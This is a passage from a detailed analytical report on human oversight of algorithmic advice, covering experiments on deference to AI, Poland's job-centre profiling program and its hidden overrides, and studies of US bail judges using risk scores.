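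The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. I doubt this figure because the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 such trials, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the 45% mostly reflects that the advice was right about half the time.

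The experiment couldn't test omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. Participants also had to give a judgement before they saw any advice, a technique covered in the section on doctors.

### Cognitive surrender

The term "cognitive surrender", mentioned earlier, comes from research on chatbots at the Wharton business school. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define it as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer replaces both intuition and careful thought. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one task but stays in charge of the reasoning. Cognitive surrender is close to what we have called deference.

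Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Some participants worked alone, and others could ask a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

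Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice has a Cohen's h of 0.81, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

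The effect persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for each correct answer and told how they had done, although Shaw and Nave think payment and feedback may have weakened it. This agrees fairly well with the flight experiments on accountability, where giving students a reason to be careful reduced their errors but did not eliminate them. People were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, got less enjoyment from thinking, or scored lower on a reasoning test.

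I'm less sure that "surrender" is the right word. Anyone who gives the chatbot's answers any weight will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, so the accuracy figures can't show whether participants thought carefully about how far to trust it or just copied its answers. On these figures, access to the chatbot would improve overall accuracy if it were right more than 37.5% of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Most participants had probably used chatbots that were right much more often than that, so trusting this one wasn't foolish.

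Experiments using bat-and-ball puzzles can't establish Wharton Executive Education's (2026) claim to managers that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments also differ from casework, because participants chose whether to ask for advice and no one else suffered if they were wrong. A caseworker can't avoid seeing the recommendation, but she gets only a score and two words, which may be less persuasive than a chatbot's fluent explanation.

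### Unfair advice

Most of the laws in the previous section assume that a human reviewer will help prevent unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, first published in 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested one way this assumption could fail. The experiments concerned decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that conflicted with it.

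In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The same was true of the 904 participants in the second. They also showed selective adherence, following a negative prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This happened whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. Again, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, with the help of a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the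 earlier ones in both its date and its kind of participant, so officials might also have been less prejudiced than the public all along, or better at recognising what the researchers were looking for.

These experiments compare advice from a machine with advice from a person. People may trust both too much, so a finding of no difference doesn't mean that they judged the advice well. For an office that would otherwise have no adviser, the comparison with unaided students in the flight simulator experiment is more relevant.

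In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one that the researchers had designed to be fair. The two groups followed the recommendations equally often, so human oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

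This is less surprising because a single file reveals little about discrimination. Even a recruiter who noticed that the system rejected many women might attribute the pattern to the applicants. In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need clear guidance on when to override. The applicants were fictional and no real employer was watching, so the experiment can't show how often discrimination would persist after human review at a bank. It does give some reason to check the system's records for discrimination rather than rely on reviewers to notice it.

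Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the error much easier to spot. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one pupil's five answers to an exercise, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of five out of ten. The suggestion was harsh for some teachers, who saw four correct answers and should have given eight, and lenient for others, who saw only one and should have given two. The researchers told half the teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI grader.

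When the suggested mark was lenient, labelling it as a colleague's or an AI's made no significant difference. When it was harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. Statistical adjustments raise the difference from 0.20 to 0.30 points, which gives the study's headline figure of 22%. A teacher who accepted the suggestion unchanged would have been three points out. Teachers who believed they were correcting an AI therefore still removed nearly half of the error on average, and the effect of the label was small by comparison.

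Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the AI's harsh marks alone because they thought it was competent and responsible. But this seems unlikely, because they also report that teachers rated the AI well below the human colleague on such qualities, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. Teachers might instead have expected a machine to be strict and thought that strictness was part of its job.

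If the result carries over to benefits, staff would be slowest to correct the recommendations that hurt claimants. But that is a big extrapolation from this experiment, in which each teacher marked one exercise, no real pupil received the mark, and the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. A caseworker who suspends a payment may have to deal with an angry claimant the next day, which could make her more willing to question harsh advice.

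Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the AI most. The cadets, who knew more about AI than the public did, were less likely to follow its wrong advice. Both findings can be true, because being comfortable with technology is different from knowing where it goes wrong. But in the study of cadets, participants' knowledge and experience of AI didn't significantly predict their errors in a model that controlled for their group. An office's most computer-literate staff therefore won't necessarily be its best reviewers.

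A biased program may also affect people's judgment after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. The task was so easy that error rates were close to zero, except on one type of image for which an AI gave wrong advice. People who had worked with the AI kept making the same mistake after the researchers took the AI away.

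*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports that a warning reduces this effect. In one of its experiments, 93% of participants told about AI error later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The people who made the most mistakes with the AI also tended to rate its suggestions as more helpful, with a correlation of 0.43. Favorable staff feedback about a program may therefore come from the people it misled most.

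This also complicates the earlier suggestion that an inspector ask experienced staff to reread a sample of files. If those staff have worked with the program for years, they may make the same mistakes as the program about payments of arrears, and the inspector would conclude that nothing was wrong. She would do better to use people who have never seen the program's advice, or to investigate the claims directly.

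## Polish job centres and the profiling of the unemployed

In 2014, Poland's labour ministry gave job centres a program for sorting unemployed people. The ministry had much less information than the researchers in the experiments, who knew which advice was wrong and recorded every choice participants made. It could count how often staff rejected the program's recommendations, which they very rarely did. But staff also entered most of the answers the program used to make its recommendation, so they could change the result without rejecting anything.

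The job centres had far too little money to help everyone who needed it. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got any training, subsidised work or similar help. The law gave priority to groups at special risk, such as the young and the long-term unemployed, but these groups made up about 90% of the register, so in practice staff chose who got help. The ministry promised that profiling would make the choice objective and uniform across almost 350 local offices.

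### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

The program was an electronic scoring sheet with 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age, sex and education, from the office's records, and a client counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total meant a lower employability rating. Being a woman added one point. The maximum total was 155. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a total above 22 put someone in profile II, and a total above 59 put them in profile III.

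Many of the questions were about attitudes. Someone who wanted a job because other people expected it got six points, while someone who wanted to develop professionally got none. Readiness to work without a contract counted as a good sign, although Polish labour law requires a written one.

Suppose a 52-year-old woman left school early and has been out of work for more than two years. She registered as unemployed mainly to get the free health insurance that comes with it in Poland.

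| Answer on the form | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Female | 1 |
| Lower-secondary education or less | 8 |
| Out of work for 24 months or longer | 6 |
| Lives in a village far from employers | 5 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 |
| Would not have registered if already insured | 4 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | 7 |
| Can't say when she could start | 8 |
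| Prepared no job application last month | 4 |
| Wants work in order to secure a pension | 2 |
| **Total** | **54** |

If her other answers score nothing, she is in profile II, but six more points would move her to profile III. (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur add that the software multiplied the scores by coefficients, which this example ignores.)

The profile determined what help she could apply for. The shares below are those that Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, gave in January 2018.

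| Profile | Share | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I (most employable) | 2% | Mainly job placement, with training or a business grant in justified cases |
| II | 65% | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and business grants |
| III (least employable) | 33% | Only special programmes and outsourced services, which few offices offered |

Profile III therefore cut off nearly all help for the people the program rated furthest from a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The profile's one advantage was that people in it kept their health insurance without having to look for work. Someone who was ill and had registered only for the insurance might have preferred this profile.

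According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry adjusted the formula on pilot data so that 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the other two. It did not base the thresholds on research into who benefits from training. In 2015 it quietly changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated in its own documents that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed.

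Unlike the risk scores in earlier sections, the Polish score didn't predict any particular event. A benefits office can at least investigate whether a claim contained an overpayment, but a job centre had no comparable way to check whether a person really belonged in profile II. The law required only that the help be appropriate to the person's needs. Even a complete record of overrides would therefore not have shown which ones were right, and without that no one could apply the break-even rule.

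### What the counsellor could change

The counsellor had the final say and could accept the profile the program calculated or choose another. Accepting it required no explanation, but a counsellor who chose another profile was supposed to type in a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe a green on-screen warning reminding counsellors that the software recorded every profile they changed. The ministry could then check the changes.

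The ministry also suggested in its handbook that counsellors could change the profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This is a rather one-sided example of reasonable grounds for an override, because it invites counsellors to act on suspicion of the person, whereas the Council of Europe's guidelines concern doubts about the computer. The ministry worried that people would lie to get help they weren't entitled to, and advised counsellors not to show them the questions or the list of possible answers.

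Unemployed people had no formal way to appeal against their profiles. Some of those the researchers interviewed didn't know they had been profiled. One man said the counsellor had simply started asking questions. He had never learned his profile, and asked the interviewer what the profiles were.

### An override rate of 0.58%

The usual figure for overrides is below 1%. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts it at just under one in 100 cases, based on "some early statistics". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give 0.58% of all profilings, citing a letter the ministry sent to job centres in 2015. In their later article, they cite a ministry report on profiling in 2014. The article's footnotes differ on the period the data cover, with one giving the first six months and another the first years. Six months is more likely, because the program started in May 2014 and the report's title limits it to that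 year.

So the figure probably doesn't describe the system's whole life. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, who draw on a later study, say only that counsellors corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. The true rate for 2014 to 2019 could be several times 0.58% and still be low. Overrides were also likely to be rarest in the early months, because the offices had to profile everybody already on their books as well as new arrivals.

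The ministry's letter also reported that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, though people quote this figure less often. It is compatible with the override rate of 0.58%. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor profiled 234 people once, that rate comes to about 1.4 overrides per counsellor. Since half of the counsellors made none, the other half would have made about three each. Most counsellors who overrode the program therefore seem to have done so a handful of times at most, but a large share of all counsellors knew how to override it and were willing to.

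AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons why staff didn't override the algorithm more often. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The short interviews make the first reason plausible. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Spending two minutes typing a justification would have made a four-minute interview 50% longer.

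The second reason fits the design of the software, which reminded counsellors that it was recording their changes. The ministry had no similar check on counsellors who accepted a bad profile, so accepting was safer for a counsellor worried about blame.

A third possible reason is that counsellors believed the ministry's claims that the program was objective. This would be closest to automation bias as psychologists describe it, but the evidence is mostly against it. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to override the program despite being critical of it. It attributes this to the policy, conditions in the offices, and ways of working around the program that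 left no trace. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a further analysis of the Polish system, argues that earlier research on oversight concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected such conditions.

Some counsellors may also have accepted profile III because it suited them. Job centres with better employment results got extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. One senior manager told the researchers he wanted his staff to "pick raisins", meaning spend the budget on the people most likely to find work. At one office, counsellors saw people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A counsellor there called profile III "a big plus" because she didn't have to look after the people in it and had more time for those she could help. She thought many people in profile III weren't interested in a job anyway. She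 could have agreed with the program's recommendations without trusting its calculations.

### Steering the answers

The override rate covers only decisions made after the program produced a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's interviews suggest that counsellors used much more discretion before that, when they asked the questions and chose which answers to tick.

Some of this was unavoidable, because the questions sounded open-ended but counsellors had to record each reply by choosing from a fixed list that the unemployed person couldn't see. The question about what made it difficult to find work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors therefore had to improvise when someone was homeless. One ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only obstacle was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation"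 if she thought it was hygiene. A counsellor at another office looked for a further problem that was on the list, such as poor health or a lack of conviction about needing to work. That lack of conviction scored eight points, the maximum for any answer.

Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers. The woman in the example might say that she would take a minimum-wage job if there were a bus to it. The counsellor could tick that she would take such work under certain conditions, which scored one point, or decide that she didn't mean it and tick that she would rather stay out of work, which scored seven. In the first case her total would be 55 and she would stay in profile II. In the second it would be 61 and she would lose access to nearly all help. In both cases the counsellor could accept the program's recommendation, and the ministry's statistics would show no override.

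Counsellors affected the answers in other ways too. Some read the questions out as written and others explained them in their own words. One experienced counsellor said "we need to steer" the conversation when asking what people would do to improve their chances, because people didn't understand the question. Some counsellors may have skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. For example, a counsellor might infer from old records of refused job offers that someone wasn't motivated, although the person's circumstances had since changed.

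A counsellor who ticks the nearest available answer and accepts whatever profile results is honestly interpreting a bad form. If she instead decides on the profile first and then picks answers that produce it, she is making a hidden override through the inputs. Most of the examples in the interviews are of honest interpretation, but there is also evidence of hidden overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that staff sometimes used the data they entered to influence the result. Niklas describes some clerks who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, and others who treated the computer's result as final or as one part of a wider assessment.

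At one office, counsellors made sure that homeless people were placed in profile III, whatever the program calculated. They could have done this by overriding the result openly or by adjusting the answers. Either way, the decision had little to do with the score, since homelessness wasn't on the form.

Nobody knows how common hidden overrides were. The published quotations come from a few offices, and counsellors who steered answers had good reason not to mention it. But hidden overrides could have been rare and still far outnumbered open ones. Suppose that in 1,000 interviews counsellors openly changed six profiles and steered the answers in another 50. The recorded override rate would be 0.6%, while the real one would be 5.6%. A low override rate is generally weak evidence that a program made the decisions, and the official rate here is even weaker evidence because it leaves out hidden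 overrides.

### Decisions without a trace

The rule about written justifications probably encouraged this. It made an open override slow and visible, while ticking a different answer on the form took no extra time and required no reasons. A counsellor who disagreed with the program therefore had an incentive to change the answers, which nobody checked, instead of openly overriding the result. The probation officers discussed earlier also had to write reasons, and the same could happen wherever staff enter some of the data and rules on overrides apply only to the output.

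A counsellor could use a hidden override to help an unemployed person, for example by keeping the woman in the village eligible for training. But a counsellor who disliked her could use the same method against her, and in both cases the file would show a set of answers, a score and a counsellor who agreed with it. If she complained, the office could say that the computer had calculated her profile from her own answers. She couldn't dispute those answers because she had never seen which ones the counsellor had ticked.

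Supervisors and the ministry also lost information. They would have learned that the form needed another answer if counsellors had openly overridden thirty profiles and typed "homeless" as the justification. Thirty ticks beside "too much competition" would instead have suggested that homeless people faced a crowded job market. Anyone who later used the data to improve the scoring would have relied partly on answers that counsellors had chosen for their effect on the score.

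The ministry claimed in 2015 that the program's uniform criteria had greatly reduced the variation between the decisions of different staff. A rate of agreement above 99% does not establish this, because two counsellors who heard the same reply but ticked different boxes could both agree with the program while giving the same person different profiles. To test the claim, the ministry would have needed to have two counsellors record the same interview separately and then compare their answers. It could also have checked the total scores for signs that counsellors who knew the scoring were keeping people out of profile III. If they were, there should have been unusually many totals of 58 or 59 and unusually few of 60 or 61.

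A simpler safeguard would have been to show people the completed form and let them correct it. This would have made it easier to game the system, as the ministry feared, and AlgorithmWatch says some people did so once the scoring rules became public. However, the ministry's secrecy still left some people, mainly the counsellors, able to manipulate the form.

### The Constitutional Tribunal's ruling

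The scoring rules became public because Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, took the ministry to court for refusing to disclose them. In 2016 an administrative court held that the algorithm was public information. The Supreme Audit Office later reviewed the job centres and found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. It noted that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III.

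In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, challenged the 2014 law for allowing the use of personal data without appropriate guarantees. AlgorithmWatch explains that the main objection was formal. The statute created the three profiles but left the minister to specify in a regulation which data the job centres would collect to assign them. The ombudsman argued that the statute itself had to specify the data.

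The Tribunal agreed in 2018, in case K 53/16, and found a breach of the constitution. It also observed that the questionnaire expanded on the factors in the minister's regulation and so modified them, although a questionnaire isn't a source of generally binding law. The government then proposed an amendment to abolish the system by December 2019, and profiling ended that year.

The ruling concerned who may decide what data the state collects about unemployed people. It did not settle whether a counsellor with four minutes and a warning on the screen had effective discretion, whether counsellors were involved enough in the decisions to meet the European tests of real human review, or whether people should be able to check the answers recorded in their name. Parliament could have met the Tribunal's objection by copying the list of data into the statute, without changing the interviews.

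## American bail judges and risk scores

The programs that produce risk scores for American bail judges predict events, such as a missed court date, that either happen or don't within a few months. Economists have therefore been able to study whether judges are right when they override the scores, whereas a Polish job centre couldn't find out whether somebody belonged in profile III. In the study that tested this most directly, most judges did worse than the program and a few did better.

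### The decision and the advice

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether and on what terms the defendant may leave jail before trial. She can release him on a promise to come back, add conditions such as check-ins with an officer, demand money, or keep him in jail. If she demands more than he can pay, he stays in jail. As Albright (2025) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring him back to court and keep the public safe, and judges usually decide within minutes. A released defendant may hurt somebody, but detaining one needlessly takes away his freedom and may also make a court more likely to convict him.

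Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where a program scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of failing to appear in court and on the risk of being arrested again before the case ends. They call either event misconduct. The program adds up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and a formula turns the two scores into a recommendation. The program always recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new arrests. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest, usually with regular check-ins.

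The judge sees the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contains facts the program ignores, such as whether the defendant is homeless and exactly what the police say he did. She may override the recommendation for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled the 37,855 cases in the study. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. They paid attention to the advice, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain.

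### Outcomes nobody can observe

If a judge releases a man against the program's advice and the police arrest him again a month later, the record shows that her override was a mistake. If she detains a man whom the program would have released, he has no chance to miss a court date or rob a shop, so nobody learns whether she was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

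Researchers don't know how detained defendants would have behaved if freed, and they can't solve this problem by scoring the program only on the people judges released. Suppose judges detained low-scoring defendants mainly for threatening a witness. The low scorers who were released would then be unusually safe, making the program look better than it is. Guessing the missing outcomes doesn't help much either. The share of judges who did worse than the program is anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

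Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota. Judges rotate through shifts, so which judge a defendant gets depends mostly on when and where he was arrested. Among people arrested at the same time and place, each judge sees much the same mix of defendants. The behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges released therefore shows how similar defendants whom strict judges detained would probably have behaved.

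The researchers first estimated what share of defendants at or below a given score would misbehave if all of them were released. For example, suppose three judges see similar defendants with low scores. One releases 80% of them, and 12% of those released misbehave. Another releases 90%, and 12.5% misbehave. The third releases almost everyone, and 13% misbehave. Since the judges see similar defendants, about 13% of all low-scoring defendants would misbehave if released. If no judge releases everyone, the researchers draw a line through the judges' figures and extend it to a 100% release rate.

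They then repeated this for other scores. Each cut-off score corresponds to a release rate. For example, releasing everyone at or below a certain score might mean releasing 75% of all defendants. They joined the estimates into a curve showing how much misconduct would result from following the program at any release rate from about 70% to 100%.

Next, they compared each judge with the curve at her own release rate. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, her rival is a program that also releases 75%, namely those with the lowest scores. Her result is

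Δ = M(judge) − M(program at the same release rate),

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. If Δ is positive, she did worse than the program.

Matching the release rates separates disagreement about the cut-off from disagreement about the prediction. A judge who accepts the program's ranking of defendants but is more lenient will release more people and still be on the curve. She can be above or below it only if she ranks defendants differently. The test therefore doesn't count leniency or strictness as a mistake. Unlike the break-even rule, it also doesn't require researchers to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

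Finally, because a judge with few cases can look good or bad by chance, the researchers estimated the share of judges who truly did worse than the program, rather than counting those who appeared to.

### Worse than the program, and possibly worse than chance

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the program would have at their own release rates, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. Following the program at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents a year. Angelova and colleagues later published a version of the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same main results.

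The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the program. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the data are consistent with any share from about 78% upwards. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges.

It also depends heavily on an extrapolation. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of defendants would misbehave if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those it actually released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have misbehaved, so judges were detaining people who were safer on average than those they released. But the 14.7% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. At the top of that range, the detained defendants would have been riskier than the released ones.

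Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate per released person than it does now. But because more people would be free, the number of incidents would rise from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants. Another 17 in every 100 would wait for trial at home instead of in jail, which may well justify the extra incidents.

### What the better judges did

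To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers divided all the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. A judge with only a 15% chance of beating the program would count as high-skill. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the program's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. Skill also seemed to last, since judges' results in the first and second halves of the period had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

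Both groups overrode the program about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the program uses. Experience, politics, sex, race and a law degree didn't predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, though this estimate is rough because there were only 62 judges.

High-skill and low-skill judges seem to differ mainly in how they used private information, meaning information the program didn't have. The researchers built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the program's data. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the program. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so their private information must have helped them. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, and would have made fewer mistakes by sticking to their usual habits and ignoring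 their private information.

Low-skill judges were harsher than high-skill judges toward defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct very well. They were more lenient toward defendants for whom an officer had noted an aggravating factor, which does predict misconduct.

Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while out awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by almost nothing for white ones. Unlike Meehl's observer, who knew that Professor Glotz himself had a broken leg, these judges were treating one person's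 crime as information about someone else.

Better prediction may explain only part of the difference. High-skill judges were about 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on monetary conditions. If treatment and supervision prevent some misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from their choice of whom to release.

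### Aims other than preventing misconduct

The comparison assumes that judges want only to prevent misconduct at whatever release rate they choose, and the law in this city forbids them to consider anything else. A judge who released a man because he would lose his job if jailed would be breaking that rule. If he was riskier than the people she detained, she would also look unskilled in the data, even though she might have done more good than harm.

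Angelova and colleagues checked whether such aims explained their results. The results were nearly the same when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. When they split defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the program in each subgroup. Concern for racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the results either. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the program in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, and judges who beat the program on accuracy tended to have smaller gaps too. These checks would miss an aim that affects decisions in all the groups, such as keeping parents with their children.

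The study's findings may also not apply well to judges who question defendants. Judges in this city generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge who questioned the defendant might learn something useful or be misled by his manner.

Sentencing is a harder case because the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges tended to be lenient with young offenders even though the tool rated them as high-risk. Albright cites their work as an example of judges responding to a score differently depending on a person's age. Youth predicts reoffending, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy. Counting such overrides as errors assumes that judges should base sentences only on the risk of reoffending.

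### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

Albright studied why judges follow algorithmic advice, using a change in Kentucky that gave them a recommendation in addition to the risk prediction they already had.

In early 2011, court officers in Kentucky were scoring each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The scoring didn't change, so in principle judges learned nothing new about any defendant. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a short reason, such as "flight risk".

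The legislature was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants scored below its cut-off of 14, but before the change judges had released only 32% without money bail. To match existing practice, the cut-off would have had to be 4.

After the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting point of 31%. But some of this increase could be due to the prediction, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which a few may have ignored before.

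To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because the label changed from "moderate" to "high" at the same score and more people above it had felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 points. Correcting for judges who had only just begun to use the labels puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is a rise of roughly 30% to 40%.

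If the share of defendants who avoided money bail rose from 31% to about 46%, judges still overrode the new recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered.

### Blame as a reason to follow advice

Albright thinks the recommendation worked by giving judges cover. If a judge lets someone go and he commits a crime, the public can see her mistake. If she demands money and he stays in jail because he can't pay, nobody can show that she was wrong. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge demands money when

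m × B > d × D,

where m is the chance of misconduct if she doesn't, B is the blame she would then face, d is the chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, and D is what his detention costs her. Suppose m is 10%, d is 50% and D is 1. If B is 6, she demands money, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If the state has recommended leniency, she can say she was following its advice, which might reduce B to 4. She now lets him go, because 0.4 is less than 0.5, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

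A judge who reasons like this may not trust the score. Her behaviour would look like automation bias in the records, but training her to be more sceptical of computers wouldn't change it, because she follows the score to protect herself.

Albright didn't measure blame, however, and describes the results only as consistent with this account. The recommendation may instead have given judges information. The word "moderate" gives no probability, so judges may have taken the new advice as a sign that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had thought. Albright's best evidence against this comes from people accused of misdemeanours who had a score of 0. Judges had little need of a recommendation to know that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This doesn't rule out that some judges thought they ought to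 respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier not to give a reason.

Elections provide some further support for the idea that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, even though the judges were following the advice more often.

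In the flight simulator experiments, students who were held accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors. Judges who face election are accountable to voters, who hear about a released defendant who commits a murder but not about a detained defendant who would have committed no crime if released. This kind of accountability gives judges a reason to follow harsh recommendations, but not to check whether they are accurate.

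### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Withholding advice at random is the cleanest way to measure its effect. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants using their age and criminal history. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", for which the defendant pays nothing in advance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Its counts give the following rates of disagreement with the tool, shown next to the rates from the mid-Atlantic city.

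| Judge disagreed with | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, advice shown | Dane County, advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh advice (detain or cash bail) | 54% | 48% | 57% |
| Lenient advice (release) | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| All advice | 18% | 24% | 30% |

The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 76% when the judge had. Little of that 76% agreement therefore reflects deference, since the judge would have decided nearly all of those cases the same way alone.

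Another weakness of the override rate is that it depends partly on the mix of advice the tool gives. In the table, judges in the two places responded to each kind of advice in much the same way, but the overall rate was higher in Dane County because the tool there gave harsh advice about twice as often.

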